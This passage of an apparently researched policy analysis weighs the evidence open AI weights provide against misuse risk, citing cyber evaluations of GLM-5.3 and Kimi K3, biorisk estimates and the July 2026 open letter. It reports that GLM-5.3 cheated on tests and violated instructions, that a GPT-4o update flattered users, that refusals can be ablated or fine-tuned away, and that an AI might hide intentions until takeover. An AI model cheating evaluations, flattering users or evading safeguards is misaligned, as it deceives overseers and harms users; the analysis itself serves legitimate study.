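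This evidence does not show whether either government has secretly trained its own frontier model. The companies' announcements and the ChatBIT paper came from people who chose to publish, so they reveal little about programs whose staff are ordered not to publish. Export controls would not expose such a program either, because a government that keeps a model for its own use does not export it.

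## How much public evidence about AI capabilities comes from open weights?

The claim's last step is that the public knows less about AI when developers keep weights private. How much less depends on what people learn from open weights now. The most important public news about AI capabilities in 2026 came from closed models, because those models are stronger. Open weights have mattered more for checking developers' claims and for research that outsiders cannot do through a paid service.

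### What people can do with the weights

A test is easiest to repeat on a model that stays the same. If the developer of a closed model updates or withdraws it, nobody outside the company can rerun earlier tests. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* One benefit of open models that the paper lists is that providers can't change or retire them once people have the weights.

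Retesting models matters because old tests stop being informative. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that it offered only to selected cybersecurity defenders. The size of its lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in attacking software was easy to miss, because both models scored close to the maximum on many of the available benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI could see the gap clearly only after other researchers released harder benchmarks. Anyone with the hardware can run a new benchmark on an old open model, but they can run it on an old closed model only while the developer still offers that model.

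Weights also let researchers study what happens inside a model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which a person with the weights can record and change. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues compared the activations of 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless requests. In each model, they found one pattern that largely controlled whether the model refused. Erasing the pattern mostly stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. A closed service normally returns only the answers, so outsiders could not have done this experiment on one.

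Other research also depends on open models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that the release of DeepSeek's R1 enabled independent safety research on a model near the frontier. AISI says that some of its Model Transparency team's work requires weights. These examples do not show what share of safety research uses open models. Without open releases, large developers could still study the insides of their own closed models, but far fewer people could do this research or check the results.

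People who have the weights can also measure a model's abilities after removing its safeguards. But Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harmful purposes before release. The technical reports for most other such models included no tampering tests.

Outsiders can run similar tests on a closed model only if its developer sells fine-tuning. Government evaluators can get more access. In 2026, British and American officials tested leading American closed models with the surrounding safeguards switched off.

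A rival government can test open weights without the developer's help. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has done this repeatedly with Chinese models. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. That November, it found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. In 2026, it evaluated DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Chinese researchers can run the same public benchmarks on the same weights and object if the results differ. This is a check on any temptation an American agency might have to make Chinese models look weak or dangerous.

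China cannot check American claims as easily, because most of the strongest American models are closed. Hedlin argues that the two countries could more easily agree on safety standards if both developed frontier open-weight models, because their commitments would then be comparable.

### Testing Kimi K3 without its weights

Evaluators do not always need public weights to assess an open-weight model. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability on 23 July, before Moonshot released the weights. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot later released them under a custom licence.

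One of the tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a vulnerability and tries to turn it into a working attack, earning partial credit for milestones such as crashing the program or reading memory that should be inaccessible. The hardest milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

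Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June. But Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. If the tasks were a random sample of similar vulnerabilities, zero successes in 41 would suggest a true success rate below about 7%.

The institutes also had the model attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5.

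Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had completed it in six or seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the test shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack but not how reliably. The simulated network also had no defenders and contained an intentional route for the attacker. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack.

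The evaluators obtained these useful findings from a hosted model, but because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, they could run only some of their tests. They had to estimate its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate was less precise than those for other models, which combined more tasks from more areas of cybersecurity. AISI planned to test the model more fully once the weights were public.

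The Kimi K3 assessment suggests that governments could still learn a lot about models that developers offer only as services. Their findings would be less precise, and how the developer hosts the model would affect which tests they could run.

### What outsiders found in GLM-5.3

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August 2026. Within about two months, at least four outside groups had published or shared results on its hacking ability. In its assessment of 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks and put it about four months behind the American frontier.

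Researchers at Anthropic also ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3 (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 (14%) for Claude Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance. In under five months, Z.ai had thus nearly matched a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release.

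Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has a commercial interest in this comparison. Other researchers can check the GLM-5.3 result by downloading the model, but they need Anthropic's service to check the Claude result.

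The Japanese government's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October. It found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) ("Attack-code ability of China's open AI GLM-5.3 is more than double its predecessor's"). Z.ai had made the same claim in its model card.

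The ExploitBench scores are also consistent with Z.ai's claim. CAISI and AISI had measured 24% for GLM-5.2, and Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The second score is about 2.3 times the first, although the testers may have set up the benchmark differently. Z.ai appears to have been truthful on this point, and people don't need to trust the company to believe the claim.

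*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, a security testing company, found that GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks but violated its instructions in separate evaluations. A model that cheats on a test may score above its actual ability, so it helps if several groups examine how it reached its answers.

The outside groups could have discovered much of this through Z.ai's paid service, which opened two weeks before the weights came out. But Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. A tester who used the service might have measured the effects of the screening along with the model's capabilities.

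### How far open models trail the frontier

Evidence from open weights always lags somewhat behind what AI can do. Researchers usually measure this lag by finding the earliest closed model with about the same score as an open model and counting the months between their release dates.

AISI's July study compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts per task. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst with little security knowledge could solve to ones that need an expert with more than ten years of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched a model released five months earlier.

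The open models did worse in long attacks on simulated networks. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier even when new. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also made no special effort to elicit the open models' best performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

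Other evaluators get different figures.

| Evaluator | Open model | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber tasks | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall capability | About 8 months |
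| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months on average |

The DeepSeek figure comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, the cyber index figure from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the overall average from Epoch AI.

Evaluators disagree on whether open models are further behind in hacking than in general. Epoch AI's figures suggest that they are, but a CAISI assessment (NIST, 2026) put GLM-5.2 level with a four-month-old model in hacking and a six-month-old one overall.

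Estimates of the lag for individual models are also imprecise. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's overall index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, which suggests a lag of about five months. But the confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. The low end is below the score of GPT-5, which came out eight months before Kimi K2.6, and the high end is above the score of GPT-5.5, which came out three days after it. Taken at face value, the interval is consistent with a lag of eight months or with no lag.

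Open models' lag behind closed ones has nevertheless shrunk. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. AISI's tests of open models released between January and September 2025 showed a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking.

All these estimates measure the lag from the closed model's release. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a lag of four months means open models reached that level seven months after the closed model did. Outsiders rarely know how long a developer has had a model, so they can't correct for this.

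A lag of a few months matters most when abilities are improving fast. AISI reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023. Someone who studied only the open models available at the time would have seen no sign of these jumps.

### What people learn about closed models

The public learned about those two jumps anyway. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI tested GPT-5.5 on 95 short tasks and found that it was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated network attacks.

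Academics tested Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a benchmark they had created, although the public could not use the model. Anthropic reports that it achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 vulnerabilities. The only other model to achieve this did so on two, with the help of special software. (Fasano and colleagues reported 56 successes, but they were counting individual attempts rather than vulnerabilities.) The academics also examined some of the attacks closely. For one vulnerability, Mythos Preview built an attack that worked almost every time, whereas known attacks worked only some of the time.

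This is better evidence about the frontier than any open model provided at the time. But Anthropic decided who could test Mythos Preview, and other researchers could not repeat the work unless Anthropic gave them access. Developers have commercial reasons to allow such tests when they expect impressive results. They have less reason when a result could lose them sales, and much less when it could prove that they had broken a capability ban.

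Developers also publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and what they found. A developer can test its strongest model before release and without safeguards, which outsiders often cannot do. It also chooses which results to publish.

Ordinary users find problems in closed models too. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively and encouraged some to harm themselves. Casper and colleagues note that people outside the company identified the problem after release, and OpenAI restored the previous version. They could see the problem in the model's answers, so they didn't need the weights.

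Closed developers also know more than open developers do about how people use their models. They can look for misuse in their logs and publish what they find, whereas nobody can monitor every copy of an open model. Researchers can learn a lot from a model's weights about what it can do, but very little about how often people use it to cause harm.

### What open weights leave out

Many open-weight releases include little besides the weights. Developers often withhold the training data, which researchers would need to find out where a dangerous ability came from. Some developers remove hazardous material from the data before training. Casper and colleagues report that studies of this method have had mixed results and are hard to compare, partly because developers often do not disclose how much data they removed.

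Safety reports are also uneven. Özcan and colleagues write that Meta released Llama 4 without publicly assessing the model against the company's own safety framework. They also criticise Mistral for publishing a policy on filtering users' requests but no further tests of dangerous capabilities. Outsiders can fill some of these gaps by testing the weights themselves, if they have the time and money. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

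An open model reveals little about the models its developer keeps private. People who study GLM-5.3 cannot tell from it whether Z.ai is developing a stronger model. Open models also reveal little about military systems, even those built on an open model, such as ChatBIT. If an army trained its own model in secret, public weights would at most suggest what a competent team with similar resources could do.

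Findings from open models can still be useful evidence about closed ones. For example, fine-tuning removed safety training from both Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so researchers who had studied only Llama-2, the open model, would have been right to expect the same result for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Findings will not always carry over, especially when the closed model is much more capable.

### If developers withheld only hazardous models

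A narrow ban might lead developers to withhold only models near a danger threshold and keep publishing the rest. Researchers could still study the internal workings of modern models, and nearly all ordinary uses of open weights would continue. But the public would lose independent evidence about the models it had most reason to worry about.

GLM-5.3 is the kind of model likely to be withheld. Without public weights, Anthropic, CAISI and the Japanese institute would have had to use Z.ai's service, if Z.ai allowed it. Outsiders would also find it harder to tell whether a developer had withheld a model for safety or for profit.

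The loss would grow over time. Suppose an international limit barred the release of any open model better at hacking than GLM-5.3. If GLM-5.3 was four to seven months behind the frontier when it came out and closed models kept improving, open models would be 16 to 19 months behind in hacking a year later. They could still keep pace in subjects the limit did not cover.

Developers could reduce the loss by publishing versions without the hazardous ability, but this is easier in some fields than in others. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which developers greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology by filtering whole areas of science out of the training data. They consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same skills. GLM-5.3, for example, has the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to its model card,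 which attributes all its gains, including the unexpectedly fast ones in hacking, to later training. Efforts to improve a model's programming may also improve its hacking.

### If developers withheld all large models

A broad or vague ban, or one with very severe penalties, could lead developers to stop publishing large models altogether. If they still sold access, most benchmark scores would remain public. Epoch AI's index already ranks closed models alongside open ones, and the assessment of Kimi K3 shows that governments can test a hosted model, though less thoroughly.

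Independent research on how large models work internally would suffer much more. Researchers outside the big companies would have to use small or old models, and could not be sure their findings applied to the systems people were using. Governments could no longer test a rival country's best models without the developer's cooperation. Evaluators working inside companies could replace some of this research and testing, but only for the people and governments that the companies admitted.

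Little would change at first, because Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and other published models would remain available. But they would fall behind as closed models improved. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from November 2025 and February 2026 at hacking, and two stronger closed models had already appeared in April.

The public would lose far more evidence if developers also stopped selling access and kept their large models internal. Benchmarks, user complaints and most academic tests would stop along with the research on weights. People would depend on what developers and governments chose to disclose and what employees leaked.

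## Does withholding hazardous weights prevent more harm than the lost evidence costs?

Withholding the weights of the most dangerous models would stop criminals from downloading them, but the public would lose independent evidence about those models. Whether this would prevent more harm than it causes depends on how much harm people would do with the weights, how soon they could get an equally capable model elsewhere, and how much the evidence reduces other risks. Researchers have roughly estimated the harm from misuse, but nobody has measured the value of the evidence.

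### What a developer gives up by publishing

A developer that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse and cut off the people responsible. In November 2025, Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign whose operators had built software around an AI model to chain the stages of an attack. If hackers run downloaded weights on their own computers, the developer can't examine logs of their activity or close their accounts.

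The developer of an open-weight model has to rely on indirect signs, such as how criminals misuse comparable closed models or which altered versions appear on public hosting sites, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* by Concordia AI and Z.ai.

The developer also loses control over the model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to stop them refusing requests. Altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, so some of the harm from open weights is well established. One competent team can alter a model and publish the result, which lets criminals use it without having the skill to alter it themselves.

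Open models weaken many proposals for making AI safer, such as having models report malicious requests to the authorities. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, says large companies could do this with their own services, but it would not work for open models that people run on their own computers. He thinks the measure would gain "a few months at best".

Criminals misuse closed models too, and a developer that keeps its weights private may still miss a lot of it.

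### How much could open models add to the risk of a pandemic?

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) thinks publishing models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. COVID-19 killed about 30 million people, so an increase of 0.1 percentage points amounts to 30,000 expected deaths a year. This figure averages the many years in which nobody would die with the rare year in which millions would.

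Greenblatt's own total is higher, around 100,000 expected deaths a year. He does not show the full calculation. He stresses that a few very lethal events account for much of the risk, and that one widely reported attack could inspire others. The estimate assumes that nobody has published an equally capable model and that closed models have good safeguards. He calls it quite uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are.

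In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates how many people could make a dangerous virus, how many of them would try, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic and how many people would then die. He considers only attacks by individuals and very small groups. In his main scenario, AI enables an additional 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

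Righetti's second figure is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. Six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed his model gave somewhat lower estimates, with a median of 8,000.

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert estimated the chance at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% a year if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

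The experts also considered a world in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. They put the risk at 1.25% a year, falling to 0.4% if governments required the most capable models to be closed, developers protected them against jailbreaks, and companies that make DNA to order screened their customers and orders. Private weights were only one part of this package, so we can't tell from the survey how much they would reduce the risk alone. If they accounted for an eighth of the reduction, they would lower the risk by about 0.1 percentage points a year, close to Greenblatt's figure, but their share could be much larger or smaller.

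These estimates roughly agree, but they are not fully independent, which makes their agreement less reassuring. Righetti worked on both his own model and the survey, and Greenblatt already understood his figure to be similar to the experts'. All three also depend on judgment, because there have been very few biological attacks to learn from.

### What happened when novices used AI in a laboratory

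Some of these forecasts depend on AI helping people do practical laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that scientists use to carry genes into cells.

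The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and participants had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Only four people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing human cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, but this difference could plausibly be chance. They also tended to get further through the individual steps. But when they assembled pieces of DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

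The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, but so few succeeded that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

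Still, the result makes some forecasts look too high for the models of mid-2025. A simple calculation from the completion figures gives a 95% range for AI's effect of about −10 to +7 percentage points. Righetti's scenario requires a 10-point increase, although he was considering influenza, not this set of tasks. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had already matched top virologists on the written test that experts associated with a fivefold increase in risk, yet novices with access to o3 and other leading models were no more likely to finish the tasks.

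The experts may still be right, since they were forecasting the risk in 2028. A trained biologist might also benefit from AI much more than a beginner, and today's models are much stronger than those in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and later tools make fewer errors. Since open models have recently trailed closed ones by only months, the trial is better evidence about the open models already in circulation than about the ones a ban would keep private.

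### Attacks with cheap open models

Evidence of criminal use is much stronger for hacking. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the falling cost of these attacks largely to attack software that anyone can obtain, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

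The attack software directs a model through the steps of breaking into a system. Security professionals designed these programs to test their clients' defences, but criminals now use them too. The programs work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run against many targets. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission's systems in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups are using it.

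The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) advised organisations on how to defend themselves, and much of its message was reassuring. The attackers exploited only known kinds of weakness, their activity was usually easy to detect, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of it.

The report is good evidence that open models help criminals, but it does not show how many attacks would have failed without them. The agency did not separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access. The rise began soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, but Martin does not name any particular model. If Z.ai had withheld the weights, criminals could have continued with older open models or bought access to closed ones. They might have succeeded less often or paid more, and a closed developer could have blocked some of them.

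Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to respond to the break-in by OpenAI's prototype. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC judged that capable open-source models probably make it easier to build tools for both attack and defence. David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief who co-wrote the November post, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

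### When withholding prevents little

The marginal risk of releasing an open model is the part of the harm criminals do with it that would not have happened with the models and tools already available. If criminals can easily get an equivalent model elsewhere, withholding this one will not prevent much harm.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger version of OpenAI's gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had similar scores, and their weights were already public, so withholding gpt-oss would have done little to stop someone looking for biological help.

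A new open model probably adds little risk if other open models already match its abilities, but the added risk may be large if only closed models do, since criminals would gain those abilities without the monitoring that closed models have. Casper and colleagues say it remains unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones, and Concordia AI and Z.ai note that most evaluations still do not make such comparisons systematically.

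Many small increases in risk can also add up to a large one, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns. Suppose each new open model is 10% more dangerous than the best one before it, and regulators consider a 10% increase acceptable. After ten releases, the best open model is 2.6 times as dangerous as the original, even though every release passed. Regulators could avoid this by comparing each model with a fixed starting point, but they would then have to judge the latest developer partly on risks earlier developers created.

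Withheld weights may also leak if thieves or employees copy them, as apparently happened with Llama 3.1 405B. Competitors can copy a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, training one model on the answers of another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that distillation on an industrial scale can bring China's best models within a few months of America's. A developer that sells access to a closed model therefore gives competitors some of what they need to build an open one.

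Even without theft or copying, another developer may soon publish an equally capable model. If so, a company that withholds its weights only delays access to the capability. A ban that binds every developer would prevent more harm because criminals could not get the capability from another developer's release, but researchers would lose more evidence for the same reason.

Few people can run the largest models. Concordia AI and Z.ai expect misuse of these models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. The difficulty of running them offers some protection against a lone amateur, but much less against a state's hackers or a criminal who rents computers and sells access. Hardware also gets cheaper, so in a few years many more people may be able to run a model that only a company can run today.

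### A break-even calculation

Suppose a developer could publish a model that would add 0.1% a year to the chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people. If it withholds the weights for six months, it avoids

0.5 × 0.001 × 30,000,000 = 15,000

expected deaths. Now suppose that publishing the weights would teach people something that makes another disaster of the same size less likely. Publication would save as many lives as it cost if it reduced the chance of that disaster by 0.05 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.95%.

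More generally, publishing saves more lives than withholding if

b × (1 − a) > h × t

where b is how much the evidence from the weights reduces the chance of the other disaster, a is the share of that benefit people would get from other sources anyway, h is the yearly chance of a pandemic that the weights would add, and t is the number of years for which withholding keeps the ability out of criminals' hands. The number of deaths cancels out because both disasters are the same size.

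| Situation | Expected deaths avoided by withholding | Reduction needed for publishing to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Six months' delay, 0.1% a year | 15,000 | 0.05 points |
| Two years' delay | 60,000 | 0.2 points |
| Another developer publishes an equal model after two months | 5,000 | 0.017 points |
| Other sources provide half the benefit | 15,000 | 0.1 points |
| The model adds only 0.01% a year | 1,500 | 0.005 points |

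The answer depends heavily on the hazard estimate. With Righetti's estimate of 12,000 additional deaths a year, a six-month delay would avoid 6,000 deaths, and the break-even reduction would be 0.02 points. Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 would raise the break-even reduction to about 0.17 points.

A longer delay can favor either publishing or withholding, depending on how much more evidence is lost. Withholding for two years avoids four times as many deaths as withholding for six months, but it also keeps the evidence from researchers for longer. If they would have learned at a steady rate, the lost evidence grows along with the deaths avoided. If they would have learned most of what they could in the first few months of testing, a longer delay loses little more evidence. But if the model is obsolete by the time they get it, the most useful evidence may be gone for good.

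A delay can also save lives after it ends if governments use the time to prepare. Greenblatt thinks much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk from models at this level. If governments introduced it during the six months, the weights would be far less dangerous when the developer published them. Without any preparation, the delay would only postpone the same risk by six months.

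Outsiders might test an open model, find that it helps people make viruses, and persuade governments to introduce DNA screening six months sooner. If screening lowers the chance of a disaster by 0.1 points a year, those six months lower it by 0.05 points, the reduction needed to justify publishing the weights. But this benefit counts only if the governments would not have acted without the public weights. If there is a one in ten chance that the weights made the difference, the expected benefit is 0.005 points, a tenth of what is needed. Government evaluators might have made the same discovery by testing the model privately.

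These numbers are invented, because researchers have not measured how much a published model changes what governments do or how much safer it makes later systems. The value could even be negative. Greenblatt worries that publicity about AI and biological weapons could give terrorists the idea, and that researchers could use open weights to make AI more capable in general. Casper and colleagues point out that it is hard to track how people use open models, which makes it difficult to weigh their harms and benefits.

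The calculation also leaves out cybercrime and the ordinary benefits of open models, such as lower prices and the ability to keep sensitive data on one's own computers. Greenblatt values the expected deaths at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubts that publishing the weights would produce ordinary benefits that much larger than offering the same model as a service.

### Why Greenblatt would still not campaign against publication

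Greenblatt thinks publishing such models probably does more good than harm, despite his estimate of 100,000 deaths a year. He puts the chance that AI systems take control from humans at about 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of all people, averaged over the possible outcomes. Open weights let researchers outside the AI companies study how to prevent this, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do.

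With 8 billion people in the world, a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone means 1.6 billion expected deaths. If a year of publication causes 100,000 deaths, it would prevent as many as it causes by reducing that total by about 0.006%. But someone who puts the chance at 0.01% expects 800,000 deaths, so a year of publication would have to remove an eighth of the risk. Two people could therefore agree completely about biological weapons and still disagree about publishing the weights.

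Greenblatt describes publication as "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and he would not campaign for it. He also thinks that people worried about AI takeover should not campaign against it at this level of ability, partly because it would hurt them politically. He would probably oppose publishing a model that could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about 50%, or one that could copy itself and survive without human help. He thinks models that greatly accelerated research on new biological weapons would probably be too dangerous to publish as well, though he is less sure about those.

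His case would also be much weaker if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their closed models, because the researchers could then do much of the same work while the weights stayed private. He guesses that removing dangerous virology from the training data could cut the risk from an open model to a half or a third, although a determined terrorist could train the model on the missing material.

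One commenter on Greenblatt's post doubted that safety researchers use large open models much. He had found little sign that they used the full weights of DeepSeek's R1 and V3, though they did use smaller models with 8 billion or 32 billion parameters. If that is typical, developers could withhold their largest models without hindering safety research much. Another participant replied that researchers do use a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and would probably move to larger ones. Casper and colleagues noted that at least some independent safety research depended on R1. Counting which models safety papers use, and for what, would help settle this.

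### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

The debate became more public in July 2026, when US officials were considering a ban on Chinese open models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and 20 other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restricting open weights. Many more companies signed later, including OpenAI, Amazon and Intel.

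The signatories accept that a developer loses control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers, and that openness lets many teams find and fix problems. They also argue that closed models are not inherently safe, since they can be stolen and can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If everyone depends on a few closed models, one such failure could affect many people.

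The last argument is directly about the value of evidence, since a hidden failure in a widely used model could do great harm. The argument about defenders is plausible for hacking, where a defender can use a model to find and fix a flaw before an attacker finds it. But the letter gives no estimate of either benefit and does not mention biological weapons. Many signatories also have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia, for instance, sells chips to the people who run them.

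Amodei replied within days that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and said that stopping American companies from using Chinese ones would not stop criminals. Instead, he wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would have to apply worldwide, including in China, to be effective. Anthropic competes with open models, so its commercial interests are opposed to Nvidia's, but a testing requirement that also covers its own models is harder to dismiss as protectionism.

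Amodei disagrees with the signatories most clearly about biology. He worries that AI could quickly help someone turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years even in the best case. A software company can send out a fix overnight, but a government has to develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. If he is right, giving attackers and defenders the same model would favour the attackers.

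Neither side quantifies the value of the evidence from open weights. The signatories treat that value as large, while Amodei expects pre-release testing to provide much of what society needs to know. If he is right about testing, *a* in the break-even formula is high and publishing is harder to justify. But the tests would have to be honest and thorough, and the public would need to see enough of the results to trust them.

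### Should society wait for a small disaster?

Scott Alexander is neutral about open weights in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026). He expects criminals to cause serious damage with open models, after which governments will probably restrict them. He thinks people worried about AI should save their political influence for dangers that might give no warning, such as a superintelligent system that hides its intentions until it can take over.

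His argument depends on dangers growing gradually. He reasons that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median number of deaths in the attacks he looked at was zero. An early AI-assisted attack might therefore kill two people instead of one, and governments would respond before anything much worse happened.

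The strongest objection, according to Alexander himself, is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack in the short time between a slight improvement and an enormous one. But he thinks it more likely that AI would make attacks both more frequent and deadlier, and that hacking alone would get governments' attention.

Another problem with waiting is that terrorists would keep the weights they already had, even if a government banned new releases after a small attack. This may not matter much if the best open model at that point could cause only small disasters, unless someone later found more dangerous abilities in it.

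AI Frontiers' 2025 commentary sets a higher standard for restrictions, arguing that governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence of a risk that they cannot reduce more cheaply in other ways. For example, banks can block suspicious payments, and companies that make DNA can check their orders. Keeping the best models closed would leave users dependent on a few large companies. By August 2025, developers had shared about 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, which suggests that people do much more with open weights than study their dangers.

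The commentary claimed that the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages. For biology, the trial by Hong and colleagues gives this claim some support, at least for beginners using models from that summer. The claim no longer holds for hacking, given the NCSC's findings and the abilities of GLM-5.3.

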